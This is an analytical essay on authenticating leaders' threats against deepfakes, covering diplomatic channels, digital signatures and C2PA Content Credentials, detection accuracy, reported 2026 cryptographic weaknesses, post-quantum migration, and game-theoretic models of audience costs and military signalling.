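Embassies also send written notes. The most common kind, the note verbale, is written in the third person and carries initials and the embassy's stamp instead of a full signature. Anyone with a scanner could copy the stamp. The foreign ministry can trust the note because someone from the embassy delivers it and the ministry can telephone the embassy to confirm it.

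To confirm by phone that a statement came from a leader, a ministry has to place the call itself, because a caller can falsify the number that appears on the recipient's screen. Pakistani officials therefore proved little when they said that the 2008 hoax call had come from a number at the Indian foreign ministry.

Direct lines between capitals go back to the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, when the Americans needed nearly twelve hours to receive and decode one of Khrushchev's letters. The two governments agreed the following June to set up a direct link, which opened on 30 August 1963. It used teleprinters, though it is often pictured as a red telephone. Written messages gave leaders time to think, avoided interpreters' mistakes, and didn't require anyone to recognise a voice. Each government encrypted its messages with reels of random characters, and its embassy delivered matching reels to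 the other side. A message that decoded into sensible text had therefore come from someone with the right reel.

The reels showed which government's machine had sent a message, but not whether its leader was present. When the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, used the link at the start of the Arab–Israeli war of 1967, Moscow asked whether President Johnson was at the other end.

The Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, which Washington and Moscow opened in 1988, handle more routine traffic. Their staff exchange notices in set formats, so an ultimatum would look out of place there. For example, each side gives at least a day's notice before test-launching a long-range missile, so that the other won't mistake the test for an attack. India and Pakistan have a line between the officers who direct their armies' operations. Those officers agreed by telephone to stop firing in May 2025, two days after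 the forged admission by a Pakistani general began to circulate.

| Channel | What it proves | Who can check |
|---|---|---|
| **Ambassador in person** | His government sent the message | The host government |
| **Formal note** | The embassy issued this text | The host's foreign ministry |
| **Call-back on a known number** | The person who answers works for that office | Whoever makes the call |
| **Washington–Moscow link** | The other government's terminal sent the message | The two governments |
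| **Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers** | The other centre sent the notice | The two governments |
| **Live speech to foreign reporters** | The leader spoke these words | Anyone who trusts the reporters |

Only the live speech lets a leader's own voters check. A digital signature could in principle let them check recorded and written statements too.

### How a digital signature works

A president's office that wants people to be able to check its videos could give each one a digital signature, which is a number that a computer calculates from the file and a secret key.

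1. The office generates two linked keys. It keeps the private key on a device that never reveals it, and publishes the public key as widely as it can.
2. Before releasing a video, the office runs the file through a hash function, which reduces a file of any size to a short fingerprint, commonly 64 characters long. A change to a single pixel produces a completely different fingerprint.
3. The office's device combines the fingerprint with the private key to produce the signature, which the office releases along with the video.
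4. A recipient's software calculates the fingerprint of the video it received.
5. The software then uses the public key to test whether the signature fits that fingerprint.

RSA, one of the oldest signature schemes still in use, works as follows. Suppose the office picks the prime numbers 3 and 11. It publishes their product, 33, together with the number 3, and keeps the number 7 secret. To sign a video whose fingerprint is 4, the office raises 4 to the power 7 and divides by 33. The remainder, 16, is the signature. The recipient raises 16 to the power 3, which gives 4,096, and divides by 33. The remainder is 4, which matches the fingerprint, so the check succeeds. If someone had altered the video and its fingerprint were now 5, the check would fail.

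A forger who wants to sign his own video needs the secret 7, which he can work out once he knows that 33 is 3 × 11. He multiplies 3 − 1 by 11 − 1 to get 20, then looks for a number that, when multiplied by the published 3 and divided by 20, leaves a remainder of 1. Real keys use a product at least 617 digits long, and nobody has publicly shown how to factor one that long.

A failed signature check shows only that the file, the signature and the public key do not match. Someone may have changed the leader's words, but a messaging app may also have compressed the video, or the recipient may have an old key. A ministry that treats a failed check as proof of forgery could therefore dismiss a real threat.

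A successful signature check shows that somebody with access to the private key signed exactly this file. It doesn't show that the leader said the words, since his staff could sign a deepfake, so a signature would not have settled the rumours that Hemedti or Netanyahu was dead. The check also doesn't show that the statement is recent. A forger could pass off a genuine ultimatum from an earlier crisis as new, with its signature still valid, unless the office includes the date and occasion in the signed file.

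The private key also needs better protection than a password. The hackers who planted the Qatari emir's speech had the news agency's login details, and if the agency had kept a signing key on the same system, the hackers could have signed the speech as well. An office can reduce this risk by keeping the key in separate hardware that works only when two or more officials approve.

Recipients also have to know that a public key belongs to the president. Web browsers rely on companies called certificate authorities to vouch for websites' keys. A government could have its ambassador hand over the key in person, much as embassies once delivered the reels of encryption tape for the Washington–Moscow link.

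Signatures can also expose a false disavowal. Many mail servers automatically sign outgoing email, mainly to help other servers reject spam rather than to hold senders to what they wrote. In 2016 WikiLeaks published emails stolen from Hillary Clinton's campaign chairman, and Donna Brazile, the interim head of the Democratic National Committee, suggested that some were doctored. A security researcher then showed that the mail server's signature on one of the emails she disputed was valid. The same could happen to a leader whose office signs everything by default, including drafts that leak.

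### Content Credentials

The main system for attaching signatures to media is Content Credentials, a standard written by an industry group, the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA). According to *The C2PA standard* (2026), it is the only standard of its type with meaningful adoption across industries, and cameras, phones, AI generators and editing software support it. Few browsers and social platforms show the credentials to users so far.

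A file with Content Credentials carries a manifest, a bundle of data about its history. The manifest contains assertions, such as which camera recorded the footage, what edits someone made, and the file's fingerprint. A claim lists the assertions, and the program or device that makes the claim signs it. Under C2PA rules, a later editor may remove some assertions, such as a detail that would endanger the person filming, but cannot change them. The editor must record the removal and leave the list of edits and the fingerprint in place.

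An edited file can also carry the manifests of the files it came from, so a viewer can learn that a thirty-second clip comes from an hour-long speech. This would help against forgery by omission. Readers of the Ems telegram could have learned from a manifest listing the longer original that someone had shortened it, but Bismarck would have had no reason to attach one.

C2PA's *Content Credentials* bases trust on the identity of the signing key's holder, who is usually not the speaker. *Identity Assertion* (2024) explains that the signature comes from the vendor whose software or hardware made the claim. A presidential video could therefore carry a valid signature from a camera maker without any evidence that the president's office was involved. C2PA also removed fields that earlier versions had for naming the people involved. In their place, the optional identity assertion lets a person or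 organisation prove that it controls a digital identity and state its role in making the file.

In version 2.3, C2PA extended Content Credentials to live video and plain text documents. Leaders often make threats live when they want others to believe them, and the forgeries with the largest known effects on governments, the Qatari speech and the quotation from Iran's General Vahidi, were both text. But a quotation retyped into a post carries no credentials, even if the original document had them.

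The same problem affects video, because many platforms re-encode uploads and drop the attached data. In October 2025 the Washington Post uploaded an AI-generated video with Content Credentials to eight platforms, and only YouTube gave users any sign that it was artificial. Viewers can't tell whether a platform stripped a clip's credentials or whether it never had any, so missing credentials are weak evidence of forgery until most genuine recordings keep them.

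A watermark, which is a faint pattern in the picture or sound that survives compression, can lead a viewer from a clip back to the signed original in a database. So can a fingerprint that records roughly what the clip looks like. However, if a forger replaces three words in an hour-long speech, the altered clip may still match the original, so the viewer has to compare the two recordings.

If someone plays a deepfake of a president on a monitor and films it with a phone that adds Content Credentials, the phone will sign the result. The credentials will correctly show that this phone recorded this scene at this time, but a careless viewer may conclude that the president said the words. In 2025 Nikon revoked the certificates for its new credentials service after a photographer showed that a camera's multiple-exposure mode would sign a picture that the camera had not taken. The first formal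 security analysis of C2PA's core protocols concluded that the specifications do not achieve their stated security goals, and warned against relying on them too early.

Credentials from ordinary phones could still help authenticate unscripted remarks. If a leader makes a threat at a rally and his office doesn't sign it, signed recordings of the threat from several unconnected phones at different angles would be hard to dismiss, because a forger would have to produce matching fakes on all of them.

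### What governments have done

Byman and colleagues argued in 2023 that governments would need to authenticate both public and private messages in real time. Progress since then has been slow.

In January 2024, voters in New Hampshire received phone calls in which an AI imitation of President Biden's voice urged them not to vote in the primary election. The next month Ben Buchanan, Biden's adviser on AI, said the White House was working on a way to verify its official statements and videos cryptographically. Biden left office without announcing a working system. On his first day back in office, President Trump revoked Biden's order on AI, which had called for guidance on labelling and authenticating the government's own content. There seems to have been no public progress on the plan since.

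The US Government Publishing Office already digitally signs the official documents it publishes online, including its compilation of presidential speeches and statements. The compilation is useful to historians, but it appears too late to help a ministry judge an ultimatum.

In January 2025 the US National Security Agency (NSA) and the cyber security agencies of Australia, Britain and Canada published joint guidance on Content Credentials. The agencies recommended combining the signed data with a watermark and a fingerprint, so that a viewer can recover the credentials after a platform strips them. They also said that credentials alone would not solve the problem. The guidance advised organisations that publish media, and none of the four governments promised to sign its leaders' statements.

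Ukraine has tried a simpler method. In May 2024 its foreign ministry introduced Victoria Shi, an AI-generated spokesperson who reads out consular news written by the ministry's staff. Each video includes a QR code that leads to the text on the ministry's website. Anyone with a phone can use it, unlike signatures that need special software. But the code is only a link, so a forger can add one that leads to an imitation of the ministry's site, and viewers are safe only if they check the address. If hackers get into the real site, as they did in Qatar, they can post text there that matches a forged video.

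The International Committee of the Red Cross is developing a digital version of its emblem to show attackers that a computer system belongs to a hospital or aid organisation protected by the laws of war. Enemies who trust no common authority must be able to check the emblem without revealing that they are looking. A design by researchers at ETH Zurich lets several governments endorse the key behind an emblem, so an attacker's software can accept an endorsement from any government the attacker trusts. In October 2024 an international conference of states and Red Cross organisations encouraged the work, and the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes technical standards for the internet, has since taken up the subject.

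The emblem would mark computers rather than authenticate speeches, but the same arrangement could help two hostile states that have closed their embassies. A neutral government that both trust could endorse each leader's public key.

The Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, has proposed CATALINK, a system for leaders of nuclear-armed states to send each other messages in a crisis. It would give each leader a simple device and relay short messages over a network that does not rely on the internet. The designs would be open, so every government could check that no other had tampered with the equipment. CATALINK's designers mean it to supplement existing hotlines, which mostly connect only two states and may fail in a war. No nuclear-armed state has publicly adopted it.

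The European Union requires labels on artificial content instead of certifying genuine statements. Under its AI Act, companies that supply AI generators must mark their output in a form that software can read, and people who publish deepfakes must disclose that they are artificial. These duties began to apply in August 2026, although lawmakers agreed to give generators already on the market a few extra months. The Act doesn't cover AI systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes, so a forgery by an intelligence service could fall outside it, and criminal forgers won't label their work. Gazis and colleagues note that such laws do not replace technical measures. Labels could also help forgers a little, because people who get used to seeing them may take an unlabelled fake for a genuine recording.

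### Detection compared with authentication

If a clip has no signature, a ministry has to judge it from the recording itself. Detection software looks for traces that generators leave, such as odd patterns in the image, inconsistencies between frames, or lips that don't quite match the sound. Gazis and colleagues say the field's central open problem is recognising fakes from unfamiliar generators. They also point out that compression by platforms alters the traces.

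Byman and colleagues describe how a forger can train a generator against a new detector until the detector no longer catches the fakes. The detector's makers then have to start again. A signature scheme doesn't have this weakness, because training against it doesn't help a forger find the private key.

Deepfake-Eval-2024 tested detectors on about 45 hours of video, 56 hours of audio and nearly 2,000 images that circulated online in 2024. The best commercial detectors judged 89 per cent of the audio clips, 82 per cent of the images and 78 per cent of the videos correctly. Free detectors did far worse than they had on older academic tests. Deepfake-Eval-2024 estimates that trained forensic analysts get about 90 per cent right. Generators and detectors have both improved since, so the exact figures are probably out of date.

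Suppose the target in the earlier model used a detector that is right 78 per cent of the time, for real and forged clips alike, when forgeries were common (f = 0.5). The target could be 75 per cent sure of a threat that passed, up from 46 per cent, which is enough for it to concede, but it would reject 22 per cent of the real threats.

Detectors are less useful for routine screening. If a ministry runs 1,000 clips of foreign leaders through a detector that is right 89 per cent of the time, and 10 of the clips are forged, the detector will flag about 9 of the forgeries and about 109 genuine clips. Only one flagged clip in thirteen is a forgery, and analysts who see this every day will soon start ignoring the flags.

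Even so, detection has the advantage over signatures that it needs no cooperation from the speaker, so it works on a leaked call, a bystander's video, or a recording made before signing was in use. A leader who signs his official threats can still deny an unsigned recording, and then a detector, or better still a forensic analyst with access to the original file, provides some of the best evidence against him. For an official threat, a signature is much stronger evidence than any detector's result, provided that nobody has stolen the key or broken the cryptography.

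### A weakness in the mathematics

In December 2026 it became less certain that the mathematics is sound. On the 5th, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI jointly announced that each company, while testing unreleased AI models, had discovered mathematical flaws in some of the methods that keep the internet secure. They had told the US government first, and did not name the algorithms or disclose their methods. They said the findings were not an immediate threat to the public. Three days earlier, the NSA and two other American agencies had also judged that there was no "immediate and widespread threat" to the cryptography concerned.

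Outsiders have had to guess which algorithms the companies meant. In *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, the cryptography engineer Valsorda (2026) compared the NSA's new advice with its older recommendations. The new advice tells operators to look for a list of methods that includes P-256 and Ed25519 but not RSA. Those two methods use elliptic curves, a different mathematical basis from RSA, and have keys of about 256 bits. Valsorda infers that 256-bit elliptic curves are "likely broken or significantly weaker than we thought".

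This is a reasonable reading, but neither the agency nor the companies have confirmed it. Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, point out that the guidance does not call the listed methods broken, and that none of them was ever approved for national security systems. Matthew Prince, the head of the internet company Cloudflare, said in a post that he had been briefed, and advised people to assume that anything using RSA or elliptic curves was affected (quoted in Tsai, 2026, *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*). On 3 December, Geller (2026), in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*, reported that experts saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption. In a statement two days later, the companies confirmed that weaknesses exist but did not say how hard they would be to exploit.

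A large enough quantum computer could break all seven of the signature algorithms listed for Content Credentials, which are older types. *Enum c2pa::SigningAlg*, part of the documentation for C2PA's software, lists the seven that an early version of the standard allowed, and *Cryptographic library support* lists the same seven for a later release. One is Ed25519, another is ES256, which normally uses P-256, and the other five use RSA or larger elliptic curves.

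If Valsorda is right, someone with enough computing power could calculate a president's private key from the published public key and use it to sign a forged ultimatum. A ministry that checked the signature would be more confident in the forgery than in an unsigned clip. A government that found such a method would have good reason to keep it secret, just as Britain hid that it was reading German codes in 1917.

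An attack on a different scheme suggests what a forger would gain. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reported that one of the company's AI models had greatly weakened HAWK, a new signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers. According to *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026), the attack takes a few hours against a weaker version of HAWK. It recovers private keys and signs any message the attacker chooses, so anyone can verify it by running the code. The attack affected no system in use.

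Leaders could exploit the uncertainty even if nobody forges a signature. A leader who signed a threat and then backed down could previously deny making it only by saying that someone had stolen his key. Now he can say that a foreign power calculated the key, and he can point to a statement by two leading AI companies that such cryptography has weaknesses. Specialists might rule this out for a particular algorithm, but the companies have kept the details secret, so for now voters can't easily learn whether the excuse is plausible.

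### Moving to post-quantum signatures

Post-quantum cryptography relies on mathematical problems that researchers do not expect even a large quantum computer to solve. The US standards agency NIST published its first three post-quantum standards in 2024, two of them for signatures. ML-DSA, the general-purpose one, is based on lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. SLH-DSA relies only on hash functions. Anthropic and OpenAI said that their findings do not affect these standards, and NIST (2026) said on 3 December that it remained confident in them.

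There is some doubt about lattices too. Just before the warnings, Anthropic published theoretical results about them. Matishak and Martin report that the results had no practical consequences for current systems but lowered the company's long-term confidence in structured lattices, the type that ML-DSA uses. Valsorda considers the results purely theoretical. As a precaution, an office could sign each statement with both ML-DSA and SLH-DSA and tell recipients to require both signatures, so that a forger would have to break two unrelated schemes.

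The change would be fairly small for a president's office. The office would generate new keys, deliver the public ones to foreign governments and broadcasters, and sign every statement with both the old and new keys until recipients had updated their software. Then it would have to make sure that recipients stopped accepting the old keys. Valsorda stresses that systems which check identity are secure only when no vulnerable key remains in the chain of trust. If a ministry's software still accepted the old, broken signature as an alternative to the new one, a forger would use the old one.

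The new ML-DSA signatures take up between 2,420 and 4,627 bytes, compared with 64 for Ed25519. This makes no difference to a video, but a QR code can hold at most 2,953 bytes. The smallest ML-DSA signature would fit, but not together with its public key. A printed statement or a caption on a screen would therefore have to link to the signature on a website, and viewers would again depend on getting the right address.

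A forger who breaks a key in 2028 can sign a "secret promise" and date it 2024. C2PA uses trusted time-stamps, in which an outside service signs a record of when a signature existed, so that recipients can still check the signature after the key has expired. But the time-stamps are themselves signatures, so the forger can fake them too if they use a broken scheme. An archive can protect its old statements by adding a new, post-quantum time-stamp to each one before anyone can forge the old time-stamps. This would matter more to historians and courts than to ministries in a crisis, although a forged old promise could also embarrass a government during negotiations.

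The official timetables predate the December warnings. *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (Moody, Perlner and colleagues, October 2026) sets out how NIST expects the change to happen, and *NIST IR 8547 Final* (Ivezic, 2026) reports that the plan deprecates RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography after 2030. A presidential order of June 2026 told American agencies to move their most important systems to post-quantum signatures by 2031. Anthropic and OpenAI now intend to move their own systems by the middle of 2027.

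Signatures also lag behind the rest of the transition. Ivezic (2026), in *MITRE PQC Capability Development Report*, reports that MITRE, a non-profit research organisation, found products already shipping with post-quantum key exchange, the step in which two computers agree on a secret key, while signatures lagged. Two computers can switch to a new key exchange as soon as both support it, but a signature on a public statement is useful only once everybody who might want to check it has software that can verify it.

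Valsorda suggests RSA with 3,072-bit keys or the larger elliptic curve P-384 as a stopgap. Content Credentials already permit both, so an office that signs its videos with them could switch within days. The keys inside cameras and phones are harder to replace. Some devices will never receive an update, and their credentials will fail verification once software rejects the old algorithms. Otto (2026), *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, treats the ability to change algorithms quickly as the measure of readiness, since researchers expect the attacks to improve.

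An office that replaces a signing key it no longer trusts has to convince others that the new key is genuine. An ambassador can deliver the new key to the foreign ministry by hand, as embassies did with the reels of key tape for the Washington–Moscow link. Signing the new key with the old one wouldn't prove it genuine, because a forger who had broken the old key could use it to sign a key of his own.

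## Would authenticated statements make threats credible again?

If every leader's office signed its official statements with an unbreakable key and every foreign ministry checked the signatures, forged official threats would stop fooling ministries. But adversaries would believe real threats again only if they also expected leaders to suffer for failing to carry them out, and signatures would do much less to create that expectation.

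### Signing a threat without meaning it

A leader who is bluffing can sign a threat as easily as one who means it. Signing makes the threat more credible only because it makes the threat harder to disown later. At best, it restores the audience costs that leaders faced before anyone could fake their voices, and past crises suggest that those costs were often modest.

*Designing Signals for Deterrence* (Sawada, Boleslavsky and colleagues, 2026) models a defender that holds something a challenger may attack. The challenger doesn't know whether the defender is resolved, meaning that it values the thing enough to fight for it. The defender can promise to fight and choose the audience cost it would bear for breaking the promise, up to some limit. Authentication would raise that limit, because voters could punish a broken promise more reliably. The table applies the payoffs from one of the paper's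 examples to a case in which resolved and unresolved defenders are equally common. War is worth 0.3 to a resolved defender and −1.02 to an unresolved one, and giving way without breaking a promise is worth 0.

| Largest audience cost available | What unresolved defenders do | Chance of war | Defender's average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Always bluff | 40% | 0.48 |
| 0.1 | Always bluff | 40% | 0.44 |
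| 0.6 | Bluff 22% of the time | 29% | 0.73 |
| 1.02 or more | Bind themselves and fight | 33% | 1.15 |

Raising the limit from 0 to 0.1 leaves the chance of war unchanged and makes the defender worse off. The penalty for backing down is too small to discourage bluffing, so challengers attack as often as before, and bluffers now incur the penalty when they back down. At 0.6, most unresolved defenders stop bluffing, and challengers take promises more seriously. At 1.02, even an unresolved defender would rather fight than break a promise, so challengers attack less often, but every attack leads to war.

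A government that signed its statements while its voters ignored the signatures could therefore gain nothing, or lose a little.

### Would voters check?

Foreign ministries have staff who can check signatures, but most voters would see at best a label on a screen. In autumn 2024, Trattner, Forstner and colleagues showed news previews to 6,114 adults in the United States, Britain and Norway (*C2PA Provenance Labels Increase Trust in News Platforms Across Western Countries*). A full Content Credentials label under the picture raised trust in the news source by 0.5 points on a seven-point scale. A bare logo raised it by 0.13 points on average and had no effect in the United States.

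The experiment showed people the labels, so it couldn't measure whether anyone would look for one. It also used no AI-generated pictures, and the researchers supplied some label details where the real ones weren't public. Readers trusted detailed labels more, even though they couldn't tell whether the details were true, so a forger might gain by making a similar label.

*Examining the Impact of Provenance-Enabled Media on Trust and Accuracy Perceptions* (2023) reported an earlier experiment with 595 people. According to Trattner and colleagues, the labels helped people recognise manipulative content but also reduced their trust in credible sources. Adena, Alabrese and colleagues (2025) gave 2,870 British adults the same article with either a real press photograph or an AI image. Many thought the real photograph was synthetic, and labels did little to correct such mistakes.

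Voters could instead rely on news organisations and opposition parties, which would gain by catching a leader in a false denial. In the earlier example, a leader for whom war costs 8 would fight only if the chance that voters attributed the threat to him was above 0.8. If that chance is 0.5 without a signature, and half of the voters believe a newspaper's report that the signature is valid, it rises to 0.75 and he would still retreat. He would fight only if more than 60 per cent of voters believed the report.

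His supporters could also turn the labels against a genuine recording. In the Microsoft study *Media Integrity and Authentication*, Young, Vaughan and colleagues (2026) warn of "reversal" attacks, which make authentic content look synthetic and synthetic content look authentic. For example, someone might use an AI tool to retouch the flag behind the leader. A viewer's app would then correctly report an AI edit, and the viewer might conclude that the threat is fake. Young and colleagues suggest that verification sites show which parts of a picture were edited.

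### Stolen keys and captured offices

A forger who steals a signing key can produce a threat that a ministry will believe more readily than any unsigned clip. Suppose that in 1,000 crises, 300 leaders make real, signed threats and 700 say nothing. If a forger has the key and uses it in 1 per cent of the silent cases, there are 7 forgeries, and 98 per cent of signed threats are real. The ministry will give way to all 7 forgeries, still far fewer than the 70 in the earlier case without signatures, where forgeries appeared in a tenth of the silent crises. But a ministry that has come to trust signatures may no longer telephone the embassy, a call that would have exposed the forgeries.

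People who seize an office can also seize its signing key. In August 1991 hardline officials detained the Soviet president, Mikhail Gorbachev, in Crimea and announced that he was too ill to govern. If the Soviet state had used digital signatures, the plotters could probably have signed the announcement.

Stolen keys are usually revoked, but this works only if recipients' software checks for revocation. In *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media*, Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues (2026) found that the Content Credentials standard doesn't require software to do so. Months after Nikon revoked certificates in 2025, Adobe's checking tool still reported a Nikon camera's signature on an AI image as valid. Another tool reported it as invalid, and neither mentioned the revocation. If tools disagreed this way about a leader's statement, supporters and opponents could each cite the result that suited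 them.

They also found that an attacker can replace the time-stamp on a file without detection, so an old ultimatum could appear new. Signatures can also stop working with age. An image from a pilot programme run by Arizona's secretary of state passed verification in January 2025 and failed a year later, although nobody had changed the file. A leader who retreats from a year-old threat could cite such a failure as evidence of forgery.

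A ministry can avoid most of these problems by keeping its own list of current keys, requiring the date to appear in the signed text, and calling back to confirm an ultimatum before acting on it. Voters and small news outlets can't avoid them this way because they rely on public tools.

### Remarks that nobody signed

In August 2017 President Trump told reporters that North Korean threats would be met with "fire and fury". Governments don't digitally sign spoken answers to reporters. Nobody could seriously doubt that Trump had said it, because cameras and journalists were in the room, but a leaked call or a bystander's video has fewer witnesses to confirm it. If the public learns to treat unsigned statements as unofficial, leaders can make threats in unsigned remarks and escape responsibility for them.

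Leaders have more to gain from bluffing when voters are less likely to believe a threat came from them. If signing official statements made voters more suspicious of unsigned ones, it would reduce bluffing in official statements and encourage it in unsigned ones.

News organisations could prevent this by accepting a signature as proof that a statement is authentic without requiring one, and by continuing to hold leaders to remarks that the organisations' own reporters heard. Platforms may find this harder. Young and colleagues recommend considering whether checking tools should show the public only high-confidence results, but recognise that people may then discredit genuine recordings without provenance data.

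Signing would also give power to whoever controls the key. If two officials must approve each signature, they can delay a rash threat, or leave it unsigned so that other governments wonder why. A president's staff already do something similar when they issue clarifications, but a missing signature would be visible within minutes.

### Why leaders want deniable words

President Biden said in a US television interview in September 2022 that US forces would defend Taiwan if China invaded. A White House official then said American policy had not changed. Beijing heard a warning, while Washington kept its long-standing refusal to say whether it would fight. If the White House had signed the interview as policy, it would have given up that ambiguity. Pointedly refusing to sign it might have sounded like a retraction.

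Deniability also helps leaders keep a conflict small. During the Korean War, Soviet pilots secretly flew against American aircraft. American officials knew and kept quiet, partly because publicity could have created pressure at home for a wider war. An adversary may also find it easier to give in to a deniable threat than to a signed ultimatum, as it may with a private threat.

### Whether to sign a threat

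A simple calculation shows which leaders would sign their threats. Suppose a concession is worth 6 to the leader, and the adversary gives way to half of unsigned threats and 60 per cent of signed ones. If the adversary resists, the leader can fight or retreat. If he retreats, he loses 10 after a signed threat but 5 on average after an unsigned one, because voters may not attribute the unsigned threat to him.

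| Cost of war to the leader | Average gain from an unsigned threat | Average gain from a signed threat | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.0 (fights if resisted) | 2.0 (fights if resisted) | Sign |
| 8 | 0.5 (retreats if resisted) | 0.4 (fights if resisted) | Don't sign |
| 30 | 0.5 (retreats if resisted) | −0.4 (retreats if resisted) | Don't sign |

A leader who would fight anyway will sign a threat if the signature makes the adversary even slightly more likely to give way. A leader for whom war costs 30 will sign only if the adversary gives way to at least 66 per cent of signed threats. Signatures can therefore separate resolved leaders from bluffers, as audience costs do in Fearon's theory.

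When war costs 8, a leader who is challenged would retreat if his threat were unsigned but fight if it were signed. If the adversary gave way to 65 per cent of signed threats, the leader would sign and go to war in the other 35 per cent of cases. Wider use of signatures could thus lead to fewer challenges, with more of those that remain ending in war.

A foreign ministry will also draw conclusions from a missing signature. If it took every unsigned threat as a sign of weakness and gave way to only one in five, a leader for whom war costs 8 or more would lose 2.8 on average by making an unsigned threat. A leader for whom war costs 8 would then sign, and one for whom it costs 30 would do best to make no threat, so unsigned bluffs would disappear.

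An unsigned threat is weaker evidence of a bluff if some resolved leaders have other reasons not to sign. Suppose 30 resolved leaders and 30 bluffers make threats, and 5 of the bluffers sign. If 20 of the resolved leaders sign, 10 of the 35 unsigned threats (29 per cent) come from resolved leaders. If only 10 sign, because more of them want to stay vague or to spare the adversary's pride, 20 of the 45 unsigned threats (44 per cent) do, and a ministry that dismissed unsigned threats would be wrong nearly half the time.

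A standing rule could make a missing signature easier to interpret. Sawada and colleagues propose that a state decide, before it knows how much it will care about a future dispute, which visible action it will take if it is resolved and which if it is not. Because the state can't change the rule later, the actions need only be distinguishable, and it can use the cheapest one available. If it is more likely to be resolved than not, it saves money by assigning the costly action to the unresolved case, and doing nothing then signals resolve.

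A law might require the president's office to sign everything it publishes within an hour of publication. Ministries could then treat an unsigned text as unofficial without inferring anything about resolve. Sawada and colleagues doubt that a country could commit itself to making particular public statements, and no others, in given circumstances. Signing whatever the office decides to publish is a much smaller commitment, but it would not cover what a president says to a reporter.

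### Democracies, autocracies and their own fakes

An autocrat can sign a threat as securely as a president, and foreign ministries can check both signatures, but the signatures have different effects at home. Reporters in a free press can verify a signed threat and remind voters of it months later, but a censor can keep it out of the news. In some autocracies, a party committee or a group of generals can remove a leader who backs down, as the political scientist Jessica Weeks argued in 2008. They usually know what the leader said without any signature, so forgery weakens his threats less and authentication adds less. Signatures should therefore help democracies most, and democratic leaders also have more to lose by signing.

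A signature shows that a government issued a recording, but others will believe the recording only if they think that government doesn't fake evidence. In March 2024 the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank in Washington, published Byman, Linna and Subrahmanian's *Government Use of Deepfakes*, which considers whether democracies should make deepfakes. They put five scenarios to six experts, including retired generals and a former head of an American intelligence agency. In one scenario, a country about to invade its neighbour has prepared fake videos of the neighbour firing first. A democratic government considers releasing its own fake, in which the invader's leader boasts about how easily he fools his people.

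Byman, Linna and Subrahmanian advise against such fakes in general, because discovery would probably damage a democratic government's credibility. They allow for rare exceptions and list what officials should consider:

- whether the fake would work,
- who would see it,
- whom it could harm,
- whether it would be legal,
- whom it would portray,
- what it was for,
- how easily others could trace it.

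The experts were more tolerant of fakes meant for a few viewers. For example, a government might leak to Putin a forged recording of two senior Russian officials discussing treason. But one expert feared that a newspaper could reveal the forgery months later and so weaken real evidence that the United States presented in another crisis.

*Should Democratic Governments Use Deepfakes?* (2024), a later article by the same three writers, argues that a government's deepfake will usually be exposed. Fact-checkers may catch it, better detectors may identify it years later, or an agency proud of its success may leak it. Adversaries could then dismiss any damaging recording as an American fabrication.

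Governments sometimes need others to believe their warnings quickly. In early February 2022, American officials said that Russia was planning to film a staged Ukrainian attack as a pretext for invasion, and reporters pressed them for proof. If the United States had recently been caught using deepfakes, Moscow could have dismissed the warning much more easily, whether or not the White House had digitally signed it.

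### What states could use instead of words

Leaders who no longer trust recordings can meet in person, which establishes who is speaking but not whether he means what he says. After his first meeting with Hitler, in September 1938, the British prime minister Neville Chamberlain thought he could rely on Hitler's word.

Private messages carried much of the information in the Berlin crisis, but a government without a direct line has to trust a go-between. In May 1953 the US secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, gave India's prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, a nuclear threat apparently intended for China. Nehru denied passing it on, and Sechser, in *Costly Signals, Coercion, and the Use of Force in U.S. Foreign Policy*, finds no evidence that it reached Chinese officials.

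States can also spend money or move troops, which an adversary with satellites can see for itself. In *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises*, Slantchev (2005) argued that earlier theories had wrongly treated such moves only as sunk costs, because mobilising an army also ties a government's hands by improving its chance of winning.

In his model, one state holds a territory that a rival may want. The holder knows only that the rival values the territory somewhere between 0 and 1. The holder decides how much to spend on mobilising, and the rival can then mobilise in response. In one example, the territory is worth 0.6 to the holder, and a war costs the holder 0.2 and the rival almost nothing.

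The holder does best by spending 0.25. A rival that values the territory at less than 0.36 stays out, and one that values it at 0.55 or more mobilises so heavily that the holder gives way. A rival whose valuation falls between those figures mobilises only as much as it needs for the war it expects, and the two sides fight. War breaks out in 19 per cent of all cases and in 30 per cent of those in which the rival mobilises.

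Some of these wars happen because the holder doesn't know how much the rival values the territory. If it knew the value was 0.5, it would spend 0.37 and the rival would give way. Before spending anything, the holder would rather surrender the territory than fight, but after spending 0.37 it would lose the full 0.37 by surrendering and only about 0.05 by fighting. Without that knowledge it spends 0.25, which is too little to deter this rival but enough to make the holder prefer fighting to surrendering.

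States can also bluff with troops. In another of Slantchev's examples, war is costly for the rival, so the holder spends only 0.07 and gives way if the rival mobilises seriously. About 13 per cent of the rivals that mobilise would have backed down if the holder had resisted. The holder doesn't resist because the other 87 per cent would fight.

Any government with an army can mobilise it, so Slantchev saw no reason to expect democracies to signal better than autocracies when both have that option. If forgery led states to rely more on mobilisation and less on statements, democracies would lose whatever advantage a free press had given their threats.

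### Would a shift to deployments be more dangerous?

Fearon's comparison of the two kinds of signal implies that war would become less likely if states signalled only by spending money instead of making threats. In the example from Sawada and colleagues, such defenders would go to war 17 per cent of the time, compared with 29 to 40 per cent in the table. Resolved defenders would spend just enough that unresolved ones wouldn't copy them, and unresolved ones would give way when attacked.

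Few military measures in a crisis are pure spending, however. Slantchev suggests that exercises far from the likely war zone might qualify, but almost any other measure changes what a state can expect from fighting. His numbers also come from a case in which defending is slightly easier than attacking, so the holder never gains by striking first. When speed matters, mobilisation can be more dangerous than in his model. Russia ordered general mobilisation on 30 July 1914, and Germany, whose war plan depended on defeating France before Russia was ready, declared war on Russia two days later.

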